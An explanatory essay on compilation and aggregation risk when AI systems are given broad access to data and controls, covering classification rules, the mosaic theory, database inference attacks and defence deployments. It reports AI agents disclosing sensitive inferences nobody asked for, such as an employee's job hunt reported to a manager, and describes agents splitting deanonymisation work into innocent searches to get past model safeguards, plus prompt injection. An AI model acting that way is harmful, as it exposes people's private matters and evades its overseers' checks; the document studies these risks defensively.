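# Compilation and aggregation risk in AI systems with broad access to information or control

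## What broad access means and why it is being granted

Compilation and aggregation risk is the risk created by combining information or controls that used to be separate. Agencies that handle secrets and managers of statistical databases have long dealt with it. It now applies to AI because organisations are connecting models to many files, mailboxes, databases and machines at once, so one system can connect facts that no single employee could. A system's breadth of access is the number of separate sources it can read and separate functions it can operate.

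A logistics staff might ask such a system which military units are most likely to face readiness trouble in the next 60 days. Garrett Lee, a sales executive in Broadcom's security business, gave this hypothetical example in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. The system in his example can read maintenance schedules, supply chain information, equipment readiness data and deployment information. Each dataset has suitable controls of its own, and no single document contains the answer. A late delivery of gearboxes means little until someone compares it with the list of vehicles that need them and the date their unit deploys.

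A commander can use the answer to send spare parts, but an enemy can use it to learn which unit to hit and when. Both can ask the question in exactly the same words, so the wording doesn't reveal an attack. Without such a system, the enemy would have to steal data from four places and then find people who could interpret it, whereas one stolen login and one sentence might be enough with it. Lee sells security products and invented the case, so it proves nothing by itself, but it fairly represents the work that defence officials say they want AI to do.

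### Compilation, aggregation and concentration of control

The readiness question is a case of compilation, which means combining individually harmless items into a sensitive conclusion that none of them contains. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) describes an office example. While working on a routine request, an AI assistant comes across signs of an employee's interest in a competitor, along with a search about whether non-compete clauses are valid. Although no one has attacked the system or asked for such a conclusion, the assistant infers that the employee may be looking for another job and includes this in a report to the employee's manager.

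*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) states this problem formally and calls it "aggregation inference". Suppose a person has permission to read each of the resources $d_1, d_2, \dots, d_j$, and an AI system combines them into a result $r = f(d_1, d_2, \dots, d_j)$. The permissions on the separate resources don't determine whether that person has permission to see $r$. AI adds a further problem because $f$ is a neural network. Nobody has a specification of what it will infer, so nobody can work through the possible results in advance and mark the sensitive ones.

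Aggregation means gathering many valuable items in one place, or behind one credential, so that a single compromise exposes them all. The standard example is the theft of personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management, disclosed in 2015. CNN (2015) reported that the theft affected 21.5 million people and exposed the fingerprints of 5.6 million of them. The stolen records included security clearance questionnaires, with private details about applicants and their relatives. The theft would have done serious harm even if the thieves had never connected one record with another.

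Whoever stole the records could also have combined them with other information. According to HeraldNet's *CIA pulled officers from Beijing after breach of federal personnel records*, officials feared that the stolen background checks on State Department employees would be compared with a list of embassy staff in Beijing. Anyone who worked at the embassy but had no State Department record might be a CIA officer. The director of national intelligence later denied that the agency had withdrawn people, so the effect of the breach is disputed, but the inference is easy to follow. It adds compilation to aggregation. Because the list of embassy staff came from outside the stolen database, an organisation that looks only at its own holdings will miss this kind of inference.

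Concentration of control is the counterpart for machines. It means placing many functions under one system, so that a single fault or compromise can affect them all at once, even if no secret information leaks. If three pumping stations each have their own operator, an operator who enters a wrong pressure setting stops only one station. If one program runs all three, the same wrong setting can stop them all in the same minute, leaving no neighbouring station to take up the load.

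Official definitions tend not to separate aggregation from compilation. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines data aggregation as a "compilation of data" that may end up classified at a higher level, reveal who anonymous people are, or benefit an adversary. The distinction is worth keeping because the remedies differ. Splitting one store into ten reduces what a thief can take from any one of them, but it doesn't reduce the compilation risk if the same assistant can still query all ten.

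### What a system can do with its access

A language model alone only produces text. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools. *AGATE* (2026) lists tools for reading and writing files, executing commands, using other services, keeping a memory and delegating work. An agent's breadth of access therefore depends mostly on its tools, and changing them can make a nearly harmless model dangerous.

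Some tools let an agent read information, and others let it act, for example by changing a record, sending a payment or closing a valve. An agent that can only read can still reveal what it has read. The distinction is also less sharp than it looks, because an email tool gives an agent only a small power to act but lets it send out anything it can read, as the report to the manager illustrates.

Here, a compromise means any event in which a system's access is used against its owner's wishes. An outsider might use a stolen password or trick the system, for example through prompt injection, where a model reads material containing hidden instructions and follows them as though they came from its user. The system's own conduct can also cause a compromise, with no outsider involved. The worst single loss is the greatest harm that one compromise can do, and it can be very large even where compromises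 are rare.

How information reaches the model also affects how access can be controlled. In retrieval, software fetches documents when someone asks a question and leaves the originals in place, so permissions can be checked on every request. In training, the information shapes the model's internal parameters, which carry no permission labels, and removing one document's influence afterwards is hard. Commercial office assistants mostly rely on retrieval. Microsoft states that its 365 Copilot assistant uses only data that the person asking can already open, and that the company data it reaches does not train the underlying models. Because the permission check applies to documents, it does not block a conclusion drawn from several documents that the person is allowed to open.

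Security engineers sort harm into three types. Confidentiality fails when the wrong person learns something, integrity when someone alters data or commands without authority, and availability when a system stops working for the people who need it. The readiness example threatens confidentiality. If an intruder edited the maintenance records to make a broken unit look fit, integrity would fail, which might be worse because the commander would act on the false records. The pumping stations example involves a loss of availability.

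The older defences all divide up access. A compartment is a body of information or functions closed to everyone not specifically admitted to it. Under the need-to-know rule, even people with a clearance see only what their task requires. American rules on secrets come from an executive order, the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009). The IT Law Wiki summarises them as generally requiring a reader to show eligibility, sign a nondisclosure agreement and need the information. Least privilege, the equivalent rule in engineering, gives a program or person only the permissions its task requires.

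Need to know and least privilege both depend on someone being able to name the task in advance. A payroll program's permissions follow from its task, but an assistant meant to answer whatever comes up has no task defined in advance. Nobody could have listed the four datasets behind the readiness question, for example, until someone thought to ask it. The assistant's designers can either grant broad access in advance or accept that it will fail on the kinds of questions that make it attractive.

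### Where organisations are granting it

The clearest example of broad access being granted is military. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to deploy their AI on its classified networks. Its release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, covers networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 handles secret data, and Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes Level 7 as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. The first benefit listed in the release is that the models will "streamline data synthesis", which means they are intended to compile information.

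The announcement does not mean that the systems are already working. Breaking Defense reported that some of the companies were still finalising details, and the Pentagon gave no dates. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight had full authorisation (*DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, 2026). Permission to run on a network also does not necessarily let a model read everything on it, and the release does not specify which databases the models may access.

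On the unclassified side, the War Department says its general platform, GenAI.mil, gained 1.3 million users and hundreds of thousands of agents in five months. But an official quoted by Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, complained of being unable to build agents or give the platform access to an inbox, and compared it unfavourably with a personal subscription at home. Many of the agents the department counts are probably saved chatbot instructions with little access of their own.

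The same article describes a loss of availability that involved no attacker. The department had relied on a single company, Anthropic, for the frontier models in its classified work. After a dispute with Anthropic over contract terms, it had moved about 90% of that work to other suppliers by September. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge, called reliance on one model a mistake. Using several suppliers protects against losing one, but it helps less with confidentiality, because each additional model with access to the same data is another place where a compromise can start.

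Senior officials are pressing for more connection. In an October 2026 memo covered in ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, the deputy secretary blamed faulty classification for "trapping vital data in stovepipes". Later that month Michael ordered a study of commercial AI and cloud services on classified networks. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* reports that the study will cover, among other subjects, how vendors get access to customer data there. The study comes after the agreements and may take a year.

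Civilian employers have granted access on a larger scale, at least by number of users. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported more than 30 million paid seats for 365 Copilot. NHS England is rolling it out to 505,000 clinicians and staff, and the accounting firm EY has deployed a wider package that includes it to 400,000. These assistants at first read information, but Microsoft is now opening more than 650,000 actions in its business software to agents, across sales, finance, supply chain, personnel and customer service. The agents work under the same permissions and audit trails as human users. Microsoft's register of customers' agents held nearly 40 million entries in July and over 50 million by the autumn, according to Mint's *Microsoft posts blockbuster quarterly results riding on AI boom*.

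Industrial plants are moving more slowly from AI that advises to AI that acts. Evonik, a German chemical company, runs AI-based models at sites in Marl and Antwerp. The models recommend operating conditions and the operators decide, though Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* notes that the company is developing automatic transfer of the results to the control system. The system Honeywell plans for the Dangote refinery in Nigeria will also advise engineers, according to Chemical Processing's *Honeywell Launches AI Platform at Dangote Refinery*. Honeywell went further in a live proof of concept at Ruwais in Abu Dhabi. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) describes agents that make automated decisions and act on the operator's behalf when something goes wrong, though the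 claims come from the vendor and the customer. One stated aim is to increase what each operator is responsible for, which means fewer people would oversee more functions.

### Two premises

The argument for worrying about all this, and for doing it anyway, rests on two claims:

1. The value of an AI system grows with its breadth of access, because connections between items are worth more than the items.
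2. The harm from a compromise of that system grows with its breadth for the same reason.

If broader access makes an AI system more useful and also increases the worst loss a single failure could cause, then the most useful system an organisation could build is also the one that could do the most damage if the organisation lost control of it.

The first premise is less obvious than officials make it sound. Possible connections multiply faster than sources, but most of them are worthless, and the measured gains so far come largely from narrow tools. MeriTalk reported that an agent built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. The Army's chatbot for recruiters draws on a curated collection of approved guidance. Evonik's dashboard for a single distillation process was associated with an average 6% fall in daily steam use. Lauren Kahn, an analyst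 at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that much Pentagon work consists of printing briefing papers, filling out forms and formatting talking points. Help with those tasks is useful, but little of it requires a model that reads across compartments.

In the second premise, the words "for the same reason" fit compilation exactly, because the same inferences help both the owner and a thief. Aggregation is different, since 21.5 million stolen records do harm whether or not anyone connects them. With control, much depends on whether the functions can affect one another. The premise would also weaken if designers found a way to let legitimate users draw connections while preventing anyone who takes over the system from doing so. Much of the technical work on dividing access tries to do this.

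Three settings test the premises most. For classified reporting, an AI system would read across the compartments that intelligence agencies built to limit the damage a single traitor or thief could do. For user activity, a company or platform would let a system see what all its employees or customers write, search for and do. For industrial control, a system would operate the equipment that runs power, water and manufacturing, where a compromise can cause physical damage that restoring a backup will not undo.

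## Compilation: sensitive conclusions from harmless parts

American secrecy law has a rule for compilation that is short enough to apply by hand. Obama (2009), in *Executive Order 13526*, the order on classified information mentioned earlier, set the rule in section 1.7(e). Officials may classify a collection of individually unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that satisfies two conditions:

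1. The relationship meets the order's ordinary standards for classification.
2. None of the individual items already reveals it.

The first condition incorporates much of the rest of the order. An official with the authority to classify must make the decision. The information must belong to the government, come from it or be under its control, and it must fall into one of eight categories, such as military plans or intelligence sources. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause. Information is Confidential if disclosure could be expected to cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. Officials may not classify information if there is significant doubt about the need to do so.

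Suppose an army base produces four unclassified documents. A purchasing notice orders 120 sets of arctic clothing for delivery by 10 January. A housing memo lets members of the base's signal company suspend their parking permits from 15 January to the end of April. A training calendar puts three of the company's sergeants on a Norwegian language course. The fourth document is the canteen menu for February. Anyone who reads the first three together can guess that about 120 soldiers will be in Norway from mid-January until spring.

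If the deployment is secret, the collection passes the test. It concerns military plans, and an official could describe the damage, since a foreign intelligence service would know which unit to watch for and when. No single document gives the destination, the unit and the dates together. The menu adds nothing, so a careful classifier would leave it out.

Small changes to the facts change the answer. If the army has already announced the exercise, disclosure does no damage and the first condition fails. If the housing memo gives "deployment to Norway" as the reason for suspending permits, it reveals the unit, the place and the dates by itself, so the second condition fails and the army should classify the memo.

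### The case against classifying collections

Some classification specialists criticize the rule. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter first published as an article in 1992, argues that officials should not classify a collection of unclassified items if the compiler has added nothing of substance. An adversary who can obtain every item can also assemble them, so classifying the government's copy protects nothing, costs money and makes people take classification markings less seriously.

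The chapter relies on what it calls the keystone principle, which it takes from the Department of Energy. Under this principle, if a secret is divided into pieces, at least one piece should itself be classified. In the example of the invented base, this implies that someone made a mistake earlier, perhaps by leaving the language course on an open calendar.

It also offers an argument from arithmetic. An unclassified item does no damage by definition, and any number of zeros adds up to zero. This assumes that the damage from a collection equals the sum of the damage from its items:

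$$D(\{d_1, d_2, d_3\}) = D(d_1) + D(d_2) + D(d_3)$$

The equation fails for compilation. The three useful documents do some damage together even though each does none alone, so the arithmetic is circular.

The keystone principle is harder to argue against, but following it takes a lot of work. The army would have to find every item that could contribute to the inference and restrict enough of them to prevent it. Some items can't be restricted without defeating their purpose. Suppliers, for example, have to see a purchasing notice to bid.

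It can also be hard to decide how large a collection must be before it becomes sensitive. The chapter repeats a puzzle from 1982 in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified. It is unclear how to classify a list of 23 silos, or of 499. If guidance calls a "substantially complete" list secret, someone still has to pick the number, and the junior staff who apply such guidance have no authority to make original classification decisions. Software that enforced the rule would also need a number.

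The chapter makes an exception for compilers who add judgement. An expert who selects items and comments on them creates new information, which may deserve protection of its own, whereas a clerk who tabulates the road distances between cities adds nothing. An AI assistant that picks out three relevant documents from thousands and draws a conclusion is adding judgement as the expert does. Even on this strict view, its answer could be secret when none of its sources is, so intelligence agencies face the practical problem of how to classify AI output.

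### The mosaic theory

Government lawyers make the same argument in court, where it is called the mosaic theory. It comes up most often under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records. Exemption 1 of the Act lets agencies withhold properly classified material. An agency that invokes the theory accepts that a record looks harmless by itself, but argues that an adversary could combine it with other records to learn something sensitive.

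William Webster, then director of the FBI, argued for the theory in a 1982 article that the D.C. Circuit described in *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice*. He reported a test named Operation Mosaic and warned that people could uncover FBI sources and investigations by combining innocuous releases with records released at other times or with things they personally knew. He quoted an appeals court that had compared a piece of intelligence to a jigsaw piece, which can help to place other pieces even if it is not obviously important itself.

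The theory is at its most convincing in *Taylor v. Department of the Army*, a case from the same year summarised in FOIA Update's *Significant New Decisions*. The Army argued that ratings of major combat units, taken together, could give insight into overall military capability. The appeals court let the Army protect the ratings as a compilation, even though the parts were not necessarily classified. It pointed out that the Army's affidavits were specific about the information and the damage. The ratings closely resemble the readiness data in Garrett Lee's example of an AI system for logistics staff.

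Just Security's *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory* quotes David Pozen's definition of the mosaic theory, in which pieces of information "of limited or no utility to their possessor" gain significance when someone combines them with others. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, observes that the theory is uncontroversial as a description of the world, but that people usually offer it as an argument. Pozen examined that use in a 2005 *Yale Law Journal* article.

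In the WNYC Studios interview *Sum of Its Parts*, Pozen said the mosaic theory has no natural limit. Any fact could become dangerous next to some other fact, so the theory can justify withholding anything. He also said nobody can rebut it, because the government claims that unknown adversaries could use a record in unknown ways, and a requester can't show that they couldn't. Agencies with weak grounds for secrecy would therefore find the theory attractive. Pozen added that people always combine what they learn, so every case is in some sense a mosaic case and courts shouldn't give mosaic claims special treatment.

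His worst example was *North Jersey Media Group v. Ashcroft*. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government closed a whole class of deportation hearings, arguing that terrorists might learn something from them. The court accepted this argument for every hearing in the class without examining what each might reveal. Pozen objected in particular to the court's remark that it could not see the mosaic, because he saw no reason a court would be worse at this than anyone else.

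When he spoke, the theory had lost only once in a FOIA case. In *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*, a reporter asked for summary statistics on the FBI's use of search warrants that let it delay telling the target. The government said that adversaries could adapt to the pattern, but the court assessed that claim itself and ordered the release. The case shows that courts can test such claims when they choose to.

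Judges seem to rarely separate real mosaics from imaginary ones. *Defense and Deference* (Perlin 2020) studied Exemption 1 claims in general, whether or not they involved a mosaic. Courts upheld the claims despite substandard government submissions 76.2% of the time, and the quality of a submission had no statistically significant effect on the outcome. Many of the records may have deserved protection however badly the agencies argued. But if judges were separating real mosaics from imaginary ones, the quality of the submissions would probably have mattered.

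The government replies that judges are in a worse position to decide. The Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act* explains that courts defer because national security officials can see "the whole picture" and weigh factors that an outsider would miss. An agency only has to give a logical and plausible account. Courts still apply this reasoning. The Department of Justice's *ACLU v. CIA* (2022) records an appeals court repeating the jigsaw comparison almost word for word to protect old details of CIA activity.

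This reply is partly right. An agency often does know which other pieces an adversary holds, and it can't publish the list without completing the compilation for the adversary. But the reply doesn't fully answer Pozen's objection, because an agency that sees the whole compilation can describe the relevant part to a judge in private. The Army's specific affidavits in *Taylor* came closer to that than the blanket claim in *North Jersey*. Section 1.7(e) also supports a specific explanation, since it requires that the compilation actually reveal a relationship.

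People have also used the theory against the government. Just Security describes *United States v. Maynard*, in which the D.C. Circuit held that nearly a month of tracking a suspect's car by GPS could reveal a full picture of his life, even though other drivers could have seen any single trip. A district judge later used similar reasoning against the bulk collection of telephone records. The law professor Orin Kerr questioned how a court could tell when a mosaic has formed, which is the missile silo problem again. Still, it would be inconsistent to accept that a hundred harmless records can reveal a military secret but deny that they can reveal a personal one.

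### Salaries and hospital records

Managers of statistical databases faced a version of the same problem that they could define exactly. A company might let its analysts see salary totals but not individual salaries. Its database rejects any query about fewer than five people, so nobody can find one person's salary by asking for the total of a group of one.

Suppose the company has 40 employees, of whom 12 are engineers, and Ana is the only engineer in Lisbon. An analyst asks for two totals:

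| Question | People counted | Total salary |
|---|---:|---:|
| All engineers | 12 | €960,000 |
| Engineers outside Lisbon | 11 | €866,000 |

The database allows both, and the difference is Ana's salary, €94,000. In general, if $A$ is the set of engineers and $B$ the set of people in Lisbon, then

$$\text{total}(A \cap B) = \text{total}(A) - \text{total}(A \setminus B).$$

Computer scientists call this a tracker attack, and the group of engineers outside Lisbon is the tracker. The analyst can confirm that Ana is the only engineer in Lisbon by asking how many people each total covers.

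Raising the minimum group size to ten wouldn't help, because both groups are still large enough. Refusing overlapping questions would help, but the database would have to keep a record of every user's questions, because two analysts could each ask one and compare answers. It would also block many useful pairs of questions that happen to overlap.

The more thorough remedy is to add random noise to the answers. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in AI agents, describe differential privacy, a guarantee that the distribution of possible answers barely changes when one person's record is added or removed. Formally, for any two databases $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set of answers $R$,

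$$\Pr[M(D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in R],$$

where $M$ is the program that produces the noisy answer. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. The guarantee covers combinations too, because the values of $\varepsilon$ for successive answers add up, so an organisation can set a total and stop answering when it runs out.

This protection makes answers less accurate, especially for small groups. If no salary exceeds €200,000, one person can change a total by at most that much. The standard method with $\varepsilon = 1$ then adds noise with an average size of €200,000, which is about a fifth of the engineers' total and makes the answer nearly useless. For a company of 10,000 people with an average salary of €80,000, the same noise would change the total by about 0.025%. Noise therefore works well for questions about large populations, but badly for the questions about particular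 people and projects that an office assistant mostly answers.

Removing names doesn't solve the problem either. In *Arieff v. Department of the Navy*, a 1982 case summarised by the Department of Justice, someone requested the total quantities of prescription drugs dispensed by the physician's office for the US Congress. The records didn't identify any recipients, but the court still allowed the Navy to withhold them because a person who knew what the drugs were for could use the totals to learn intimate details of patients' care. The court borrowed the jigsaw argument from intelligence cases to protect medical privacy.

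Quasi-identifiers are details, such as date of birth, sex and postcode, that don't identify anyone individually but can in combination. If a hospital removes the names from its records but leaves these details in, anyone with a public list that has the same details next to names can match the two. In the best-known example of this kind of inference, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the hospital record of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, by comparing such records with the voter roll of the city where he lived.

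A rough calculation shows why date of birth, sex and postcode so often identify a person. Eighty years contain about 29,200 possible dates of birth, and two sexes double that to 58,400 combinations. If the 10,000 residents of a postcode area are spread evenly over these combinations, each resident shares one with 0.17 others on average. The chance of sharing it with nobody is about $e^{-0.17}$, or 84%. Real populations are less even, so the share of residents with a unique combination varies from place to place, but the three details come close to identifying most people.

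Sweeney's remedy, $k$-anonymity, makes details less specific until every combination of details in the dataset matches at least $k$ people, for example by keeping only the year of birth. It can still fail if all $k$ people have the same diagnosis, because an attacker who matches someone to that group learns the diagnosis without knowing which record is theirs. The publisher must also guess what information an attacker can find elsewhere, such as the list of embassy staff in Beijing.

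### When an AI agent does the compiling

Database attacks need someone who wants the answer, whereas an AI agent can reach a sensitive conclusion while doing something else. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* defines this risk precisely. Let $I$ be the user's request, $O = \{o_1, \dots, o_N\}$ the results that the agent's tools return, and $S$ a conclusion. Write $(I, O') \vdash S$ if the request and a subset $O'$ of the results support $S$ with high confidence. The risk exists when three conditions hold:

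1. Conclusion sensitivity: $S$ is a sensitive matter, such as a health condition, and the task doesn't require it.
2. Single-source non-inferability: no single result supports it, so $(I, \{o_i\}) \nvdash S$ for every $i$.
3. Compositional inferability: some set $M$ of at least two results does support it, so $(I, M) \vdash S$.

The first two closely match the conditions in section 1.7(e), and the third makes explicit what it means under the order for a compilation to reveal something.

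The case of the job-hunting employee from the previous section fits the definition. The employee had asked an assistant to process a weekly expense report. The bank statement showed a restaurant charge, the calendar showed a matching lunch, and the contacts list identified the lunch companion as a recruiter at the competitor. People have lunch with recruiters for many reasons, but job-hunting becomes the obvious explanation when the lunch is combined with the search about non-compete clauses.

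Least privilege would have prevented much of the harm in this case, because an expense report doesn't require anyone's search history. The researchers designed their benchmark, TOP-Bench, so that least privilege wouldn't help. To build each of its 1,000 synthetic cases, they started from a sensitive conclusion and divided it into two to five fragments. They put each fragment in a tool result that also contained something the user's task required, and added irrelevant tools to bring the total to six. They wrote the user's request last. An agent has to read every fragment to complete the task properly, so the benchmark tests whether it can avoid revealing the conclusion.

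Six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6% of cases. The researchers combine completion $C$ and leakage $L$ in one score, the harmonic mean of completion and non-disclosure:

$$H = \frac{2C(1-L)}{C + (1-L)} = \frac{2 \times 0.980 \times 0.114}{0.980 + 0.114} \approx 0.204$$

That is 20.4 on a scale of 0 to 100. The harmonic mean stays low if either part is low, so a model can't score well by finishing every task and ignoring privacy, or by refusing everything.

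One pair of answers shows that the models could have done better. The task was to check whether an anonymised record trail matched an identity check in a background review. GPT-5.4 reported that they matched and added that no details of the underlying events were available. Qwen3-32B had the same records and also confirmed the match, but it then explained that a marker in the trail indicated custody and a court outcome. Nobody had asked for this explanation, and the task did not require it.

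Leakage also rose with the number of fragments, from 78.7% with two to 93.4% with five, so scattering a conclusion over more sources did not make it safer in these tests. This may be because an agent that has to use all five sources for its task has already largely connected them.

TOP-Bench does not measure how often this happens in real use, as the researchers acknowledge. They built a sensitive conclusion into every case, while most expense reports contain none. The 88.6% is closer to the chance that an agent will reveal such a conclusion when it has the information needed to infer it. The scoring also depends on judgement. One model classified whether an answer had leaked the conclusion, another reviewed the classification, and people who checked 30% of the benchmark agreed with the scoring 90.3% of the time. Scoring errors could change the 88.6% figure, but not enough to make it reassuring.

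### Relying on the model's own judgement

The easiest defence is to tell the model to be discreet. The researchers tried three instructions: to disclose only what the task required, to consider the recipient and purpose, and to follow privacy law. With the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off, the instructions raised the combined score by about 3.4 points on average, but leakage stayed above 86%.

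Training worked better than the instructions. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on examples of good answers, then on pairs of better and worse ones. On a separate set of 500 cases, this raised its score by 16.2 points, compared with an average of 5.0 for the instructions. Completion barely fell, so the model hadn't simply learned to refuse. It still leaked in 64.8% of cases, down from 78.4%. The experiment covered only one model, with its reasoning switched off.

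The headline comparison slightly understates the effect of instructions, which helped more when models could reason first. For the four models tested that way, the instruction to disclose only what was necessary reduced leakage from 81.4% to 69.8% and raised the score from 31.2 to 45.7. But the reasoning text can also leak information. Without any special instructions, the sensitive conclusion appeared in the reasoning text but not in the final answer in 11% of cases. An organisation that stores its agents' reasoning for later inspection would be storing those conclusions too.

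TOP-Bench has no attacker, but *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) studies one that questions several agents in turn, each holding a different table. In its example, one agent can link customer numbers to names, another can link the numbers to purchases, and a third has data on insurance claims. John has no diagnosed heart condition, but he bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test. By combining the agents' answers, the attacker infers that he is monitoring himself for a heart condition. He might have bought the products for his mother, but a mistaken conclusion can also harm him, and he may find it harder to correct because no record contains it.

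The researchers built 119 scenarios that included both sensitive inferences and harmless ones, so that a defence couldn't succeed by blocking everything. They compared several ways for the agents to decide when to answer. The simplest was to reason step by step about the question. Under a "theory-of-mind" defence, an agent also estimated what the questioner already knew and wanted. There were also two voting methods, in which a single vote to block was enough. In one, an agent sampled its own decision several times, and in the other, several agents pooled their histories of questions and answers and then voted. The table gives the percentage of sensitive inferences blocked, followed by the percentage of harmless ones that succeeded.

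| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini-2.5-pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| Theory of mind | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| One agent voting repeatedly | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| Several agents voting | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

The best defences blocked about 97% of sensitive inferences, but under the theory-of-mind defence only 53% to 62% of the harmless ones succeeded. Voting among several agents gave a better balance, but the best result on the strictest measure was 61.8%. That measure counts a pair of inferences as a success only if the defence allows the harmless one and blocks the sensitive one. An office assistant with that score would fail on nearly four in ten pairs, annoying users by blocking harmless inferences and still leaking sensitive information.

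In these tests, the researchers gave the attacker a correct plan for reaching the conclusion, so the leakage figures approximate an upper bound for an attacker that has to make its own plan. But they also held the plan fixed, so the tests are less informative about an attacker that changes its approach after a refusal.

A larger limitation is that the stronger defences all relied on a list, prepared in advance, of facts that the agents shouldn't let a questioner combine. Preparing such a list is reasonable for a small set of tables, but nobody can do it for an assistant with access to a whole company's files. The method in which several agents vote creates another risk, because it collects their questions and answers in one shared record. An intruder who reached that record could read together the fragments that separate agents had kept apart.

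*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* cites a 71% success rate as direct evidence that attackers can exploit combinations of permitted data. The figure comes from *Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether an AI planner would split ordinary-sounding business requests into steps that each looked acceptable but together broke company policy. The 71% represents 10 of 14 scenarios that the researchers constructed. They used a single 20-billion-parameter model as the planner and small models as judges. Only three of the 14 scenarios involved combining personal data. The study illustrates the weakness of checking steps in isolation, but it provides little evidence about compilation.

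Its proposed remedy, a model that reviews the whole plan, caught all ten successful attacks. That result was guaranteed, because an attack counted as successful only if the same reviewer had flagged it.

Together, the experiments suggest that better models and better training can reduce leakage substantially, but that depending on either alone would be unwise. Lahjouji and Colaco reach a similar view from a wider set of work. Of the mechanisms they surveyed, only information-flow control covers both compositional leakage and inference across sessions. It works outside the model, labeling data and tracking it as software combines it.

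### What AI changes

The principle behind these cases predates AI. An intelligence officer in 1982 could have worked out the Norway deployment from three sheets of paper. Most secrets of this kind stayed secret because nobody had time to look, and AI reduces that protection by making the search faster.

A thousand documents contain 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 groups of three. An analyst who spent one minute on each combination would need about four working years for the pairs and nearly 1,400 for the groups of three. A model doesn't have to try every combination, because it can search for documents on a related subject and read many at once. It can then do the same for a different question with little extra work.

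*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* describes work by Li (2026) in which AI agents with web search linked anonymised interviews to particular people. The agents split the task into searches that each looked innocent, which also got them past the models' safeguards. The logic is the same as Sweeney's, but Sweeney needed a second dataset whose columns matched the first. An agent can use passing remarks in an interview as quasi-identifiers and search the open web for matches instead of using a voter roll.

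This strengthens the old argument against classifying collections of public items. If an adversary can assemble the items in an afternoon, classifying the government's own compilation protects even less than it did in 1992, and restricting the individual items matters more. Section 1.7(e) also becomes harder to administer, because it relies on an official being able to look at a compilation and decide whether it is sensitive, and an assistant produces a new compilation with every answer.

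AI could also help address Pozen's complaint. If an agency claims that a record would complete a mosaic, it could give a model the public material, first without the record and then with it. It could then show a judge in private whether the model reaches the secret conclusion only with the record. If so, that would be much better evidence than an official's assurance. A negative result would prove less, because a foreign intelligence service may hold pieces that neither the agency nor the court knows about.

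## Aggregation: why one large store attracts attack

Gathering records in one place increases what a thief can take, and it also makes an attack more likely in the first place.

A thief who wants money will attack a store if the chance of success $p$, multiplied by the value of the contents $V$, exceeds the cost $c$ of trying:

$$pV > c$$

Suppose a company has ten offices, each holding records worth €10,000 to a thief. An attempt on any one of them costs €4,000 and succeeds one time in four. The expected return is €2,500, so a sensible thief wouldn't try. If the company moves all the records into one store with equally good locks, the expected return rises to €25,000 for the same €4,000. To deter thieves again, the company would have to cut their chance of success from 1 in 4 to less than 1 in 25.

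Intelligence services follow this calculation less closely, since some records are worth more to them than any criminal would pay. They still save work by attacking one store instead of many. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) describes a group that has targeted IT and software vendors to reach their customers' data, and that Microsoft calls aligned with the Chinese state. Criminals use the same approach. In IT Brew's *Vercel breach indicates larger issue of outdated security* (2026), a security executive says the ShinyHunters gang attacks service providers to reach the more valuable data behind them.

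### Counting the connections

If an organisation lets one AI system read all ten of its compartments, the system can connect 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs of compartments. If the organisation instead splits the compartments evenly between two systems, each can connect 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs, or 20 in total. Neither system can connect the other 25 pairs, because each system can read only one compartment in each pair.

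| Arrangement | Pairs kept in total | Worst single loss, in pairs |
|---|---:|---:|
| One system of ten | 45 | 45 |
| Two systems of five | 20 | 10 |
| Five systems of two | 5 | 1 |
| Ten systems of one | 0 | 0 |

Splitting the system in two therefore costs the owner 56% of the connections and cuts the worst single loss by 78%.

Splitting ten compartments evenly between two systems doesn't change the average number that an attacker exposes. If every system has the same chance $p$ of being breached in a given year, one large system exposes $10p$ compartments on average, and two smaller ones expose $5p + 5p$, which is also $10p$. With $p$ at 10%, that is one compartment a year either way. The owner of two systems will have a breach in 19% of years instead of 10%, but most of those breaches will expose five compartments instead of ten.

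Splitting the system does lower the average number of exposed pairs. For the single system, the average is $45p$, or 4.5 a year. For two systems that fail independently, it is $20p + 25p^2$, or 2.25. The $25p^2$ term covers years in which one thief takes both halves and can make connections between them. To match the lower average, the single system would need half the chance of a breach, 5% a year.

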